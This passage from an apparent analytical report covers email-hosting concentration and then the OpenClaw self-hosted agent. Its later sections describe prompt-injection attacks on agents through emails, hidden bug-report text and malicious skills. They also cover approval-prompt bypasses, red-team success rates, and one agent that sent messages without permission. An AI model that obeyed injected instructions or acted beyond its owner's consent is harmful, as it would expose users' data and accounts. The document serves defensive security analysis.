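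### The concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures a market's concentration by summing the squares of all providers' percentage shares, which gives large shares disproportionate weight. The index is 10,000 (100²) when one company has the whole market and 100 when a hundred companies have 1% each.

For Berezin's 2026 figures, the calculation starts with Google, Microsoft and Proofpoint, the next largest provider named, at 1.9%:

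21.8² + 16.8² + 1.9² = 475.2 + 282.2 + 3.6 ≈ 761

The 22.4% of domains counted as self-hosted add practically nothing to the HHI, because each is its own provider with a share of about 0.00015%. Treating them as one company would wrongly add 502 points. The remaining 37.1% of domains are spread over providers without published shares. These providers add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and about 70 points if they are as large as possible (nineteen with 1.9% each and one with 1.0%). The HHI is therefore between about 760 and 830.

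The doubt about self-hosting hardly affects this result. If all the supposedly self-hosted domains used commercial hosts no larger than Proofpoint, the upper limit would rise only to about 870. The doubt would matter more if many of those domains were Google or Microsoft customers under other names.

According to Schulzrinne, the US Department of Justice treats a market as "highly concentrated" in merger reviews if its HHI after the merger is 1,800 or more. Rob's shares for email hosting across domains of all sizes give an HHI of about 300. The APNIC figures for popular domains, 41% for Google and 20% for Microsoft, give at least 41² + 20² = 2,081, which is above the threshold. Schulzrinne warns that defining the market is often the most contentious part of such an exercise, and here the method of counting alone can determine whether email hosting appears highly concentrated.

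### Counting mailboxes or messages

A regulator would probably care more about people or revenue than about domains. Suppose a town has 100 domains. Ten belong to companies with 1,000 mailboxes each, all at Microsoft. The other 90 belong to shops and households with two mailboxes each, and every one uses a different small host. Microsoft hosts 10% of the domains but 98% of the mailboxes. The HHI is 190 when measured by domains and about 9,650 when measured by mailboxes.

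No public count of mailboxes by host seems to exist for the whole internet, but a few researchers have studied messages or signs of traffic. In *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 105 million messages that reached customers of Coremail, a large Chinese email company, between May and November 2024. They read the lines that mail servers add to each message as they pass it along, and counted the companies that had handled the message before the last sending server. Microsoft's outlook.com had handled 66% of the messages. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, was about 4,000, more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

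That number overstates concentration in email overall because the study left out messages sent directly from the sender's server to the recipient's, the usual route for mail from a server like Maria's. The study also covers only mail to Coremail's customers. Google's share was 0.6%, so the study does not measure who hosts the world's mailboxes.

To deliver mail, a server must look up the recipient's MX record, so the number of lookups gives a rough idea of how much mail a domain receives. It is only rough because servers reuse answers for a while. Toorop analysed these lookups at one location of Quad9, a public DNS service. The Danish-Swedish host one.com has the most domains in Sweden, but Outlook has the most lookups. In Slovakia, too, local hosts lead by domains and Outlook by lookups.

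Counting messages can also make hosting look less concentrated. Besides counting domains, Henze and colleagues examined nearly 32 million emails from mailing lists, leaked archives, spam traps and the mailboxes of 20 volunteers. Excluding spam, only 13% to 25% of the messages received in 2016 had passed through one of the 31 cloud services, although 52% of domains used one. Many of GoDaddy's domains presumably got little mail. On the mailing lists, the share fell from 24% in 2010 to 14% in 2016, but these lists were mostly for open-source developers, who are more likely than most people to run a server. The analysis also ignored services that the recipients themselves used.

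For ordinary mail, the evidence suggests that Microsoft in particular is larger by traffic than by domains. How much larger is unknown.

### The hosts in the middle

Thousands of commercial hosts fall in size between Google and a server in Maria's living room, and many are doing well. In Switzerland, Hostpoint handled mail for 254,000 domains in 2020 and 358,000 in 2025, which raised its share from about 16% to 20%. Infomaniak, also Swiss, grew even faster. Rob finds that German hosts handle over 8% of the domains in that count. Most of these companies sell websites and domain names and include email with them.

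Mid-sized email hosts have fewer separate owners than their brand names suggest. IONOS and Strato, which Rob lists separately at 3.6% and 3.1%, both belong to the German group United Internet. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology behind websites, lists Gandi, o2switch, Yourhosting and more than a dozen other hosts as parts of one group, Your.Online. Even with such groups combined, W3Techs lists dozens of mail hosts with 0.1% or 0.2% of websites each.

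A national market can also concentrate without Google or Microsoft. Two Estonian companies, Zone and Elkdata, handle mail for about 55% of Estonia's domains. Seijsener finds that smaller hosts, those ranked 21st to 100th in each country, have generally declined.

The success of regional hosts such as Hostpoint suggests that an email host doesn't have to be very large to build a good sending reputation. A host with a few hundred thousand domains evidently sends enough mail to do so, or has enough staff to sort out problems with receivers. So spam defences may well push people off their own servers without pushing them to Google.

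### Two burdens of spam

Like Nottingham, APNIC's article blames spam for the decline of self-hosting. It says incoming spam, outgoing spam and growing traffic led domain owners to start paying someone else to run their email. *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024) also describes secure email as cumbersome to run. Neither source measures how many people moved because of these difficulties.

The burden of spam has two parts, which affect hosting differently. The first is keeping spam out of the mailbox. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes how defences moved from shared blocklists, which any server owner could use, to classifiers trained on the mail of many customers at once. The more mail a provider handled, the better its filter became. Large providers would have this advantage even if every receiver treated small senders fairly.

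But an organisation can buy filtering without moving its mailboxes. Proofpoint and its competitor Mimecast filter a customer's incoming mail and can forward it to the customer's own server. Liu and colleagues found that both companies gained customers among popular domains from 2017 to 2021. Madhavapeddy's small server rejects most spam with lightweight checks. Incoming spam is therefore a better reason to pay for a filter than to give up a server.

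The other part is getting one's own mail accepted, which is harder for a small server because it lacks a reputation. Sean Kamath, who commented on Berezin's article, still runs two servers for family domains but reports that Google usually files their mail as spam and Hotmail claims they are on a blocklist. A relay such as the one Garrett uses partly solves this problem. Many domains already authorise specialist sending services, often for newsletters and receipts. In January 2026, *The state of email infrastructure* found Amazon's service in 5.9% of the SPF records it examined, SendGrid in 4.7% and Mailgun in 4.1%. None of these shares is close to Google's share of mailboxes.

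Someone who needs a filter, a relay and a mail server may prefer to buy all three from one company. For those buyers, spam makes a complete package more attractive, though Google's and Microsoft's packages also include services unrelated to spam.

### Would it have happened without spam?

Large email hosts also offer calendars, shared documents, ample storage and apps that sync phones and laptops. A firm that subscribes to Microsoft's office software often gets mailboxes with it, so running its own server becomes an extra expense. Someone also has to update the server, back it up and repair it, even at weekends. Henze and colleagues list lower costs, less maintenance and easier growth as the main motives for moving a mail server to the cloud. They mention spam protection separately, as a reason to buy a security service. They did not survey the servers' owners.

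Web and DNS hosting have also concentrated, though spam plays little part in either. A website does not need a sending reputation to be visible, yet *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues, 2021) found that five American companies hosted more than a third of 150 million domains' websites, and that concentration had increased since 2017. A single policy change at Cloudflare shifted about 17 million domains to Google's cloud. For DNS hosting, *Traffic Centralization and Digital Sovereignty* (2023) found that ten of about 3,000 providers served 30% of the million most popular domains. Some concentration in email would therefore be likely even without spam, but the comparison cannot show how much, since websites and DNS differ from email in many other ways.

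In Estonia, Sweden and Switzerland together, the number of domains with email hosted by Microsoft grew by 94% from 2020 to 2025, while the number hosted by Google grew by only 24%. If people had moved mainly to escape spam problems, the two should have grown at broadly similar rates, because both filter spam well and have sending reputations that no household could match. Office software seems a more natural explanation for the gap, although Seijsener did not test it.

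Liu's figures put a rough limit on how much the loss of self-hosters contributed to concentration. Google and Microsoft together gained 5.2 percentage points among the popular domains, or about 4,900 domains. About 1,500 formerly self-hosted domains moved to them. Even if spam caused all of those moves, they would account for less than a third of the two companies' growth. Most of the growth must have come from domains that already used another host or had no working mail server when the study began. Spam could have driven some of those moves too, if customers of small hosts were tired of poor filtering or blocked mail, though the familiar explanation is that spam made people give up their own servers.

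Politics also affects how concentrated email hosting is. Li and colleagues found that about 30% of the mail routes they traced from Russia and Belarus used the senders' own servers, compared with 14% of messages overall. They connect this with Russia's efforts to depend less on foreign hosts since its war with Ukraine began. No one has shown that spam filters are more lenient toward Russian servers, so a government or company with a strong enough reason can evidently manage the difficulties of self-hosting.

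The sender rules of 2024 look like a poor natural experiment, because the strictest ones apply to bulk senders and would not be expected to drive many households out of self-hosting. Berezin reports that the rules produced a visible jump in the number of domains with DMARC records, but no matching drop in self-hosting, which had been falling for years.

No survey, migration study or natural experiment seems to have isolated how much spam defences affect the choice of mail host. They are probably one of several reasons email hosting has concentrated. They probably matter most for the smallest servers, whose owners have no staff and send too little mail to earn a reputation, and less for companies that already pay for office software.

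Researchers could run a better test with existing data. After a blocklist or a large receiver blocks a hosting company's whole address range, they could track the DNS records of self-hosted domains in that range for a year and compare them with those of similar domains at an unblocked hosting company. If the blocked owners switched their MX records to Google or Microsoft more often, blocking would have caused the difference. If they changed only their SPF records, they had probably hired a relay and kept their mailboxes where they were.

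## OpenClaw: what happened when people ran their own agents

OpenClaw is the best-known case of people running their own agents. Most of its recorded failures put its own users at risk, whereas Maria's mail server can be perfectly secure and still fail because other servers refuse its mail. OpenClaw's failures are therefore evidence about whether people choose large hosts to protect themselves, but they provide little evidence about whether websites refuse small ones.

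Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was a weekend project for controlling a computer through WhatsApp messages. Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name, a pun on Claude, and the project became Moltbot on January 27, 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that within four days of the second renaming it gained 60,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. By March 3 it had more stars than any other software project there. *Agents Unleashed* reports that Mac minis sold out as hobbyists bought them to give their agents a separate machine. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and Willison noted that he planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

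### The gateway and what it connects

Suppose Maria asks her agent over Telegram to find a train to Lyon. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent handles such a request. The gateway, which runs all the time on her machine, combines her message with the chat history, her installed skills and the tools it may use, and sends them to the model. The model returns either an answer or a call to a tool, such as the browser or the command line. If it returns a tool call, the gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or has failed.

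The agent's memory is stored in ordinary text files. One describes its personality and another stores what it has learned, and the gateway loads both at startup. An attacker who adds a line to either file can influence the agent until someone notices. Skills are packages of instructions and code that let the agent do new tasks, and users get most of them from ClawHub, an online marketplace. In the version that Li and colleagues examined in March 2026, the tools had all the permissions of the user's account, and passwords and keys were stored in unencrypted files.

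OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway serves one person, or a group whose members trust each other. Anyone who can send messages to an agent can use its tools. By default, the agent runs commands without asking its owner to approve them, and agents on the same gateway can read each other's conversations. These settings are reasonable for one person at home, but a company that hosts agents for strangers has to give every customer a separate gateway.

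### Why exposure to the internet is dangerous

Steinberger designed the gateway for use from the machine it runs on. By default it listens on the loopback address, which only programs on that machine can reach. Someone who rents a server and wants to open the agent's control panel from a laptop should connect through an encrypted tunnel. Making the gateway listen on all of the server's addresses is easier, but it lets anyone on the internet connect. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the project's container images, which are ready-made packages for running the software, still listen on all addresses by default, and users must add authentication themselves.

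Early versions relied partly on the local connection for protection. As Li and colleagues explain, the gateway limited repeated connection attempts but exempted those from its own machine. A malicious web page could therefore take over the agent through the owner's browser, which runs on that machine. The owner only had to visit the page, so a gateway was vulnerable even if it had never been exposed to the internet. Another flaw let a program that connected to the gateway declare itself an administrator, and a third let someone with a limited pairing code gain full control. Anyone can try to attack a gateway on a public address, whereas an attacker would first have to find a way to reach one on a home computer.

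An attacker who succeeds can read files, run commands and send messages as the user. Claw Times describes an offer to sell access to a chief executive's computer, including everything the executive had told the agent about family and finances.

Many owners were poorly prepared for this. uzyn points out in *Who is OpenClaw for?* that the software can be installed with a single command but takes a server administrator's skills to run safely.

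### Counting exposed gateways

Security companies find exposed gateways by scanning internet addresses and checking which ones respond like OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for web pages with the control panel's title and found about 1,000 at first and 21,639 less than a week later. Most required a secret token, so outsiders could see the gateway but not necessarily use it.

Other counts followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers a scan by SecurityScorecard, which judged 63% of the installations it found to be vulnerable. The company's count was still rising, and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a much higher figure from the same month. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys data again at the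 end of March. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list that records whether each installation is active, so the list presumably includes some inactive ones. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) quote a Reddit post with the lowest figure in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*.

| Count | Date (2026) | Who counted | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
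| 900+ | Not given | A Reddit user quoted by Akhond and colleagues | Gateways said to leak keys and chats |
| 21,639 | January 31 | Censys | Control panels visible from the internet |
| 40,214 | February | SecurityScorecard | Installations, at 28,663 addresses |
| 135,000+ | February | SecurityScorecard | Installations, later in the same scan |
| 63,070 | March 31 | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | Installations that responded to a scan that day |
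| 250,586 | Not given | The list described by AI Insight Log | Installations on a public list |
| 500,000+ | Late March | Press reports cited by Li and colleagues | Installations described as facing the internet |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the count of 63,070 from about the same date. It comes from a VentureBeat article that, according to Claw Times, compiled its numbers from several sources. According to the same press reports, more than 30,000 installations had serious security risks and more than 15,000 were open to known attacks. *How To Self-Host OpenClaw on a VPS*, a guide from the server rental company DreamHost, gives 500,000 as the total number of installations, which is a different quantity.

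CyberDesserts infers that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and credits the security warnings, but the figure compares scans by two different companies. Compared with Censys' own January count, the number of exposed gateways had almost tripled, although the search had also changed, so the trend is unclear. CyberDesserts also notes that closing the port removes an agent from the count without making the agent itself any safer.

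None of these scans can measure how many people run OpenClaw. A Mac mini at home with the default settings never appears in them, so they mostly show rented servers and careless configurations.

### Flaws and malicious skills

Steinberger's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* says the project received 1,309 security reports through GitHub between January 10 and April 30, 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 as real and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical, an even larger share. Many reports described intended behaviour, such as the agent running commands. The maintainers were judging their own software, but even they accepted 535 flaws as real in under four months, which is a lot.

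Several of the real flaws affected the approval system, which owners can switch on to check commands before the agent runs them. Li and colleagues describe cases where the command on the screen differed from the one that ran. In another case, an owner who chose "always allow" for a harmless command also approved whatever an attacker later put inside it.

These numbers don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than a hosted agent. Its code is public and it attracted a great deal of attention, while a company that hosts its own agent can find and fix flaws without publishing them.

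The skills were a separate problem. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish one on ClawHub. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Bitdefender scanned more than 10,700 and found at least 824, or about 8%, and later reports raised the total to 1,184. A single account had published 354 of them. Some malicious skills displayed a fake error message and told the user to paste in a command that installed password-stealing software. A weather skill copied the user's keys for other services.

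A skill can also do harm without containing any malicious code, because the model follows instructions written in plain English. Ordinary virus scanners are poor at detecting harmful instructions. CyberDesserts cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of skills carried a risk of prompt injection, a figure that includes badly made skills as well as hostile ones. Stricter checks can also flag harmless skills. Of the more than 700 cases ClawHub's moderators closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged.

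### What users and developers reported

Akhond and colleagues, at York University in Canada, collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026, and 358 GitHub issues with a security label. They used two language models to pick out 1,218 posts that might describe a security problem. Human reviewers kept 162 of these and 180 of the GitHub issues, then matched each one to entries in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, with 329 of the instances in the Reddit posts. One report can contain several weaknesses.

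The team did not test whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses. The figures do not measure how often OpenClaw fails, because people who never had a problem, or never noticed one, had no reason to post. The figures are more useful for comparing kinds of failure. The first three columns of the table follow the study, and the last is a judgement about what a careful host could do.

| Category | Share of instances | Example | Would a competent host prevent it? |
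|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | A gateway with weak authentication, or an agent that exceeds its permissions | The first mostly, the second only partly |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Keys or chats that appear in the agent's output | Partly |
| Injection | 16.7% | An email that contains instructions for the agent | Only partly |
| Execution | 11.7% | A skill that steals passwords | Partly, by checking skills |
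| Secrets | 6.7% | Passwords in plain text files | Mostly |
| Network | 4.2% | A gateway open to the internet | Yes |
| Resources | 3.5% | A loop that used about 2 million tokens overnight | Mostly, with spending limits |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | No record of what the agent did | Yes |

### Which failures a host would prevent

The secrets, network, resources and monitoring categories make up 18% of the instances. Akhond and colleagues regard these as ordinary security problems with established fixes. A host that also prevented every access and exposure problem would eliminate 72%. The share that a professional host would really eliminate must lie between these figures, because the access category includes both open gateways, which a professional would close, and agents that do things nobody asked for.

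But companies don't always do this work well. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two company-run agent products. The first fixed bugs in customers' code. The testers put instructions in a bug report that looked like blank space to human readers, and the agent followed them. Its developers had limited it to commands they considered safe, but two of these could start other programs. This gave the testers control of the server, where they could reach copies of customers' code. The second product, a service for building chatbots, left data from earlier sessions where later users might have found it.

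Two products are a small sample, and neither was a personal agent. But they show how a failure at a shared host can affect many customers at once, while a break-in at Maria's home affects mainly Maria and the people she deals with. Software based on OpenClaw isn't automatically safer than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 205 attacks on one variant, QClaw, of which 113 succeeded, including most attempts to obtain passwords and keys.

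Some failures, especially prompt injection, can happen to any agent, no matter who hosts it. An agent can also misunderstand its owner. One Reddit user connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram and complained that it then sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

Sharing an agent causes more problems. In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off the protections and let untrusted people use agents meant for one trusted person. His objection is fair if the paper is read as a test of the default settings, but owners can make the same mistakes.

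Other failures came from central services that self-hosted agents used. Moltbook, a social network where agents post and reply, opened on January 27, 2026. The security company Wiz soon found that the site had exposed a database containing private messages and credentials. Even an owner with a perfectly configured gateway could have had data exposed, because it was stored on Moltbook's server.

ClawHub is a central service too, so one malicious skill could harm every user who installs it. But being central also makes problems easier to fix. OpenClaw's *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* explains that once ClawHub marks a release as malicious and quarantines it, the normal installation command refuses it on everyone's machine. Self-hosters thus get some of the benefits of a large host while keeping control of their agents, though they have to trust whoever runs the marketplace.

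### Bans, warnings and safer settings

Employers reacted cautiously. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* advised companies to start with a very conservative policy, use separate machines and accounts for any trial, and have a person approve risky actions. The analyst who wrote it had considered installing OpenClaw at home and decided against it. Microsoft likewise recommended a dedicated virtual machine and warned against connecting a main work or personal account.

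On March 11, 2026, China restricted the installation of OpenClaw on office devices at government agencies and state-run companies, and banks told staff to declare existing copies for a security review. Yet local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on it. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity agency's response team catalogued more than 60 flaws in OpenClaw. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 Security Vulnerabilities Resolved in AI Assistant OpenClaw* reports that the developers had fixed them by mid-February.

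The developers also made the software safer. By default, most chat channels now send unknown people a pairing code instead of passing their messages to the agent. Every ClawHub skill comes with a description of its origin and a scan for hidden instructions. Approval prompts have been harder to improve. The developers admit that prompts can arrive faster than anyone can read them, and users then turn them off. The developers are experimenting with a reviewer program that would handle low-risk commands and leave only important decisions to the owner.

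OpenClaw Enterprise, announced on September 29, 2026, is for organisations. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that IT departments in most organisations ban agents like OpenClaw by default. Lin bases this on feedback from organisations and cites no survey, and the claim helps to explain why the new product is needed. Still, the claim comes from OpenClaw's own side and agrees with Forrester's advice.

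The product adds detailed permissions, records of what agents do and strict separation between users. OpenAI started it and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have helped develop it. When it was announced, it was ready only for internal trials, with version 1.0 due later that year. Any organisation can run it for free on its own machines. An employer that does so hosts its employees' agents, much as many firms once ran their own mail servers.

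### Where the agents went

Nobody has reliable figures on how many people run OpenClaw or where. OpenClaw's telemetry page describes a way to count installations, but the project has not yet switched it on, and it would not count people. Other measures differ widely. In late February, the Openclaw Newsletter listed 1.2 million weekly downloads from one software library and 3,284 installations in 30 days through another. Downloads include updates and automatic tests, so they can greatly exceed the number of users.

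Many owners evidently put their agents on rented servers. In CyberDesserts' count, about 14,000 of the exposed installations were at Tencent, 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu, together half of the total. The rest were on other clouds, mainly in Europe and the United States. CyberDesserts also cites press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in early March. By October, the documentation for OpenClaw *v2026.10.1* had instructions for 14 hosting companies, from Microsoft's Azure to small firms such as exe.dev, as well as for a Raspberry Pi at home.

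This is mostly a concentration of machines, because someone who rents a server from Tencent still controls the agent and can move its files elsewhere. With a managed service, the company also runs the software, so it has more control. In February, ai.com advertised a secure version of OpenClaw that needed no technical skill, but Willison found that visitors could only reserve a name and suspected there was no product yet.

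It is also unclear how much security influenced people's decisions to rent a server. A rented server stays on at night and is simple to set up. It also keeps the agent away from the files on its owner's laptop, in line with Microsoft's advice to use a separate machine. Fear of a rogue agent is therefore a reason to rent a server, even though a careless owner is more likely to expose a gateway there than at home.

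No researcher seems to have followed OpenClaw users over time or asked those who stopped why they did. The evidence suggests that individuals ran it on home machines, a few very large clouds and many smaller ones, while cautious organisations mostly stayed away. It does not show that security problems drove many OpenClaw users to agents such as Muse or Dots. Both arrived only in September 2026, months after the worst of the publicity, so anyone frightened off in February had few comparable hosted agents to move to.

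## Prompt injection: what a large host can and cannot do about it

Prompt injection is a good reason to choose a large host only if large hosts are better at stopping it. Size helps with some defences, but the most expensive one, training the model, also protects people who run their own agents and call the same model. Large hosts also add a risk, because an attack that works on one of their agents may work on millions.

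### Why an agent may obey an email

When Maria's agent opens the invitation to Lyon, the model receives the agent software's instructions, Maria's request and the text of the email as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Markers usually separate these parts, but the model gives some parts more weight than others only because it was trained to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. If the email includes a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it.

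Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, and they are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

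Maria's agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over its user's data. Removing any one blocks this kind of theft, though a hijacked agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files. The ability to send data out is hard to remove completely, since even loading an image from a website sends that website some data.

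Prompt injection has repeatedly affected large companies' products, and by June 2025 Willison had collected examples from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

### Training the model

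Model companies train their models to ignore instructions in emails, web pages and other material the agent reads. This defence belongs to the model layer and has large economies of scale. Finding good attacks to train on takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, but one trained model can serve millions of users.

A self-hosted agent benefits from this training whenever it calls the same model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5, Claude and Gemini among the models OpenClaw can use. Scale here favours large model companies, whether or not they host agents.

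The best models now resist most attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark from attacks in its public competitions, where people try to hijack agents. Anthropic published a comparison based on it in the July 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. For Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's Muse, the 15-attempt figure was 16.5%. Anthropic was comparing its own model with competitors' models. The attacks were also older than Opus 5, so the results show little about how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it.

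Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a far more persistent attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts. An attack succeeded if the model took a specific action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading after booking a tutor. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded.

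| Model | Can anyone download it? | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | No | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 99% | 99% |

These conditions favoured the attacker. The Gemini models ran without Google's additional defences, the attacking agents received a score after every attempt, and a model may take a harmless action more readily than a harmful one. Someone who sent Maria 320 hostile emails would also risk being noticed. Even so, only the newest Gemini model resisted the attacks in most scenarios.

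The three open-weight (downloadable) models look much safer in a weaker test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues (2026) tried one fixed attack that did not adapt to its target, and it succeeded against these models in at most 0.2% of cases. A low success rate for a fixed attack is poor evidence that a model is safe against a determined attacker.

Models small enough to run at home may be even more vulnerable to injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether models follow instructions hidden in technical documents. Three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did so 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The test did not involve agents, and the small models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But if Maria moves to a local model to keep her prompts private, she will probably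 lose some protection against injection.

Closed models, at least Anthropic's, have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it was operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. In the July tests of Opus 5, attacks succeeded in only one of 14 computer-use scenarios (7%), with 200 attempts at each, though the two sets of tests may have differed. Newer models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.6% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the older and smaller GPT-5-Nano.

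A model that resists every known attack today could become vulnerable without changing, because attackers also get better models. In Google DeepMind's tests, weaker Gemini models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, but when Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios.

### Filters, attack reports and quick fixes

A host can add classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise attacks. One kind inspects incoming emails and web pages before the agent acts on them, and another checks the agent's actions before they take effect. Both are part of the agent's software layer. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines them.

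Anthropic tested auto mode in 129 browser scenarios against professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses. They had 10 attempts at each scenario. With auto mode's safeguards off, they succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5, 81 against Opus 4.8 and 71 against Mythos 5. With the safeguards on, they succeeded in one scenario against Opus 4.8 and none against the other two, so almost no difference remained between the models.

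Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Filters also worked less well in a test of 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. A filter on incoming material reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 4 for Opus 5, but for Mythos 5 the number rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance.

A host can improve its filters without waiting for a new model. In Anthropic's earlier tests of its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, the original safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4% with the same model.

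Self-hosters can get some filters too. Google includes some defences outside the model when software calls Gemini through its cloud service. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with these defences on and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Anthropic, by contrast, describes auto mode as available in products that use its own browser connectors, so an OpenClaw agent that calls Opus 5 would get the model's training against prompt injection but probably not auto mode.

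Security companies also sell separate filters, much as Proofpoint sells spam filtering to organisations that run their own mail servers. Willison distrusts these products because even if a filter catches 95% of attacks, attackers can keep trying until one gets through.

Pooled attack reports are a clearer advantage of size. If a large host discovers an attack on one user, it can add that attack to its filters to protect its other users. Maria may not hear about an attack on a stranger's OpenClaw agent. The public could share reports, as mail servers share blocklists, but attackers can easily reword an injection, and a useful report might contain somebody's private email.

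One of Gray Swan's competitions shows how unevenly attack data can spread. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The public received 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, none of which worked on any closed model.

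Withholding the rest is sensible, since publishing it would also help attackers, but small hosts then cannot train a filter on most of the data. Self-hosters still benefit indirectly when the AI companies use the data to train models that anyone can call. No one seems to have measured how much pooled reports reduce successful attacks on real users.

Large hosts can also fix flaws for all their users at once, whereas each self-hoster has to install an update. Willison notes that companies fixed almost all the examples in that collection promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by. A host can also turn on a new defence for people who would never look for the setting. Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for several subscription plans.

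These fixes don't help much when users combine tools from different companies, because no one company controls the combination. Willison made this point about people who assemble their own agents, but hosted agents now have a similar problem. OpenAI can hardly test every combination of the thousands of apps that Dots can use.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Other defences assume that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage. They depend less on size.

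Isolation keeps the agent away from anything it doesn't need. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, and a self-hoster can use a spare computer. Isolation matters most against malicious code, which model training does little to stop. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested harmful skills in OpenClaw with four models. Skills containing executable code succeeded at least 77% of the time with every model, while those relying on written instructions succeeded 3.3% of the time with Claude Opus. But isolation doesn't protect the accounts an agent is supposed to use. If Maria's agent can send mail, someone who hijacks it can too.

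Narrow permissions apply to the agent's tools and accounts. Maria could let the agent read her calendar but not change it, and give it a payment card with a 200-euro limit. She can do this just as well as Meta can if her bank and mail provider offer such options. These limits make the agent less capable, but Fowler thinks the trade-off may be worthwhile.

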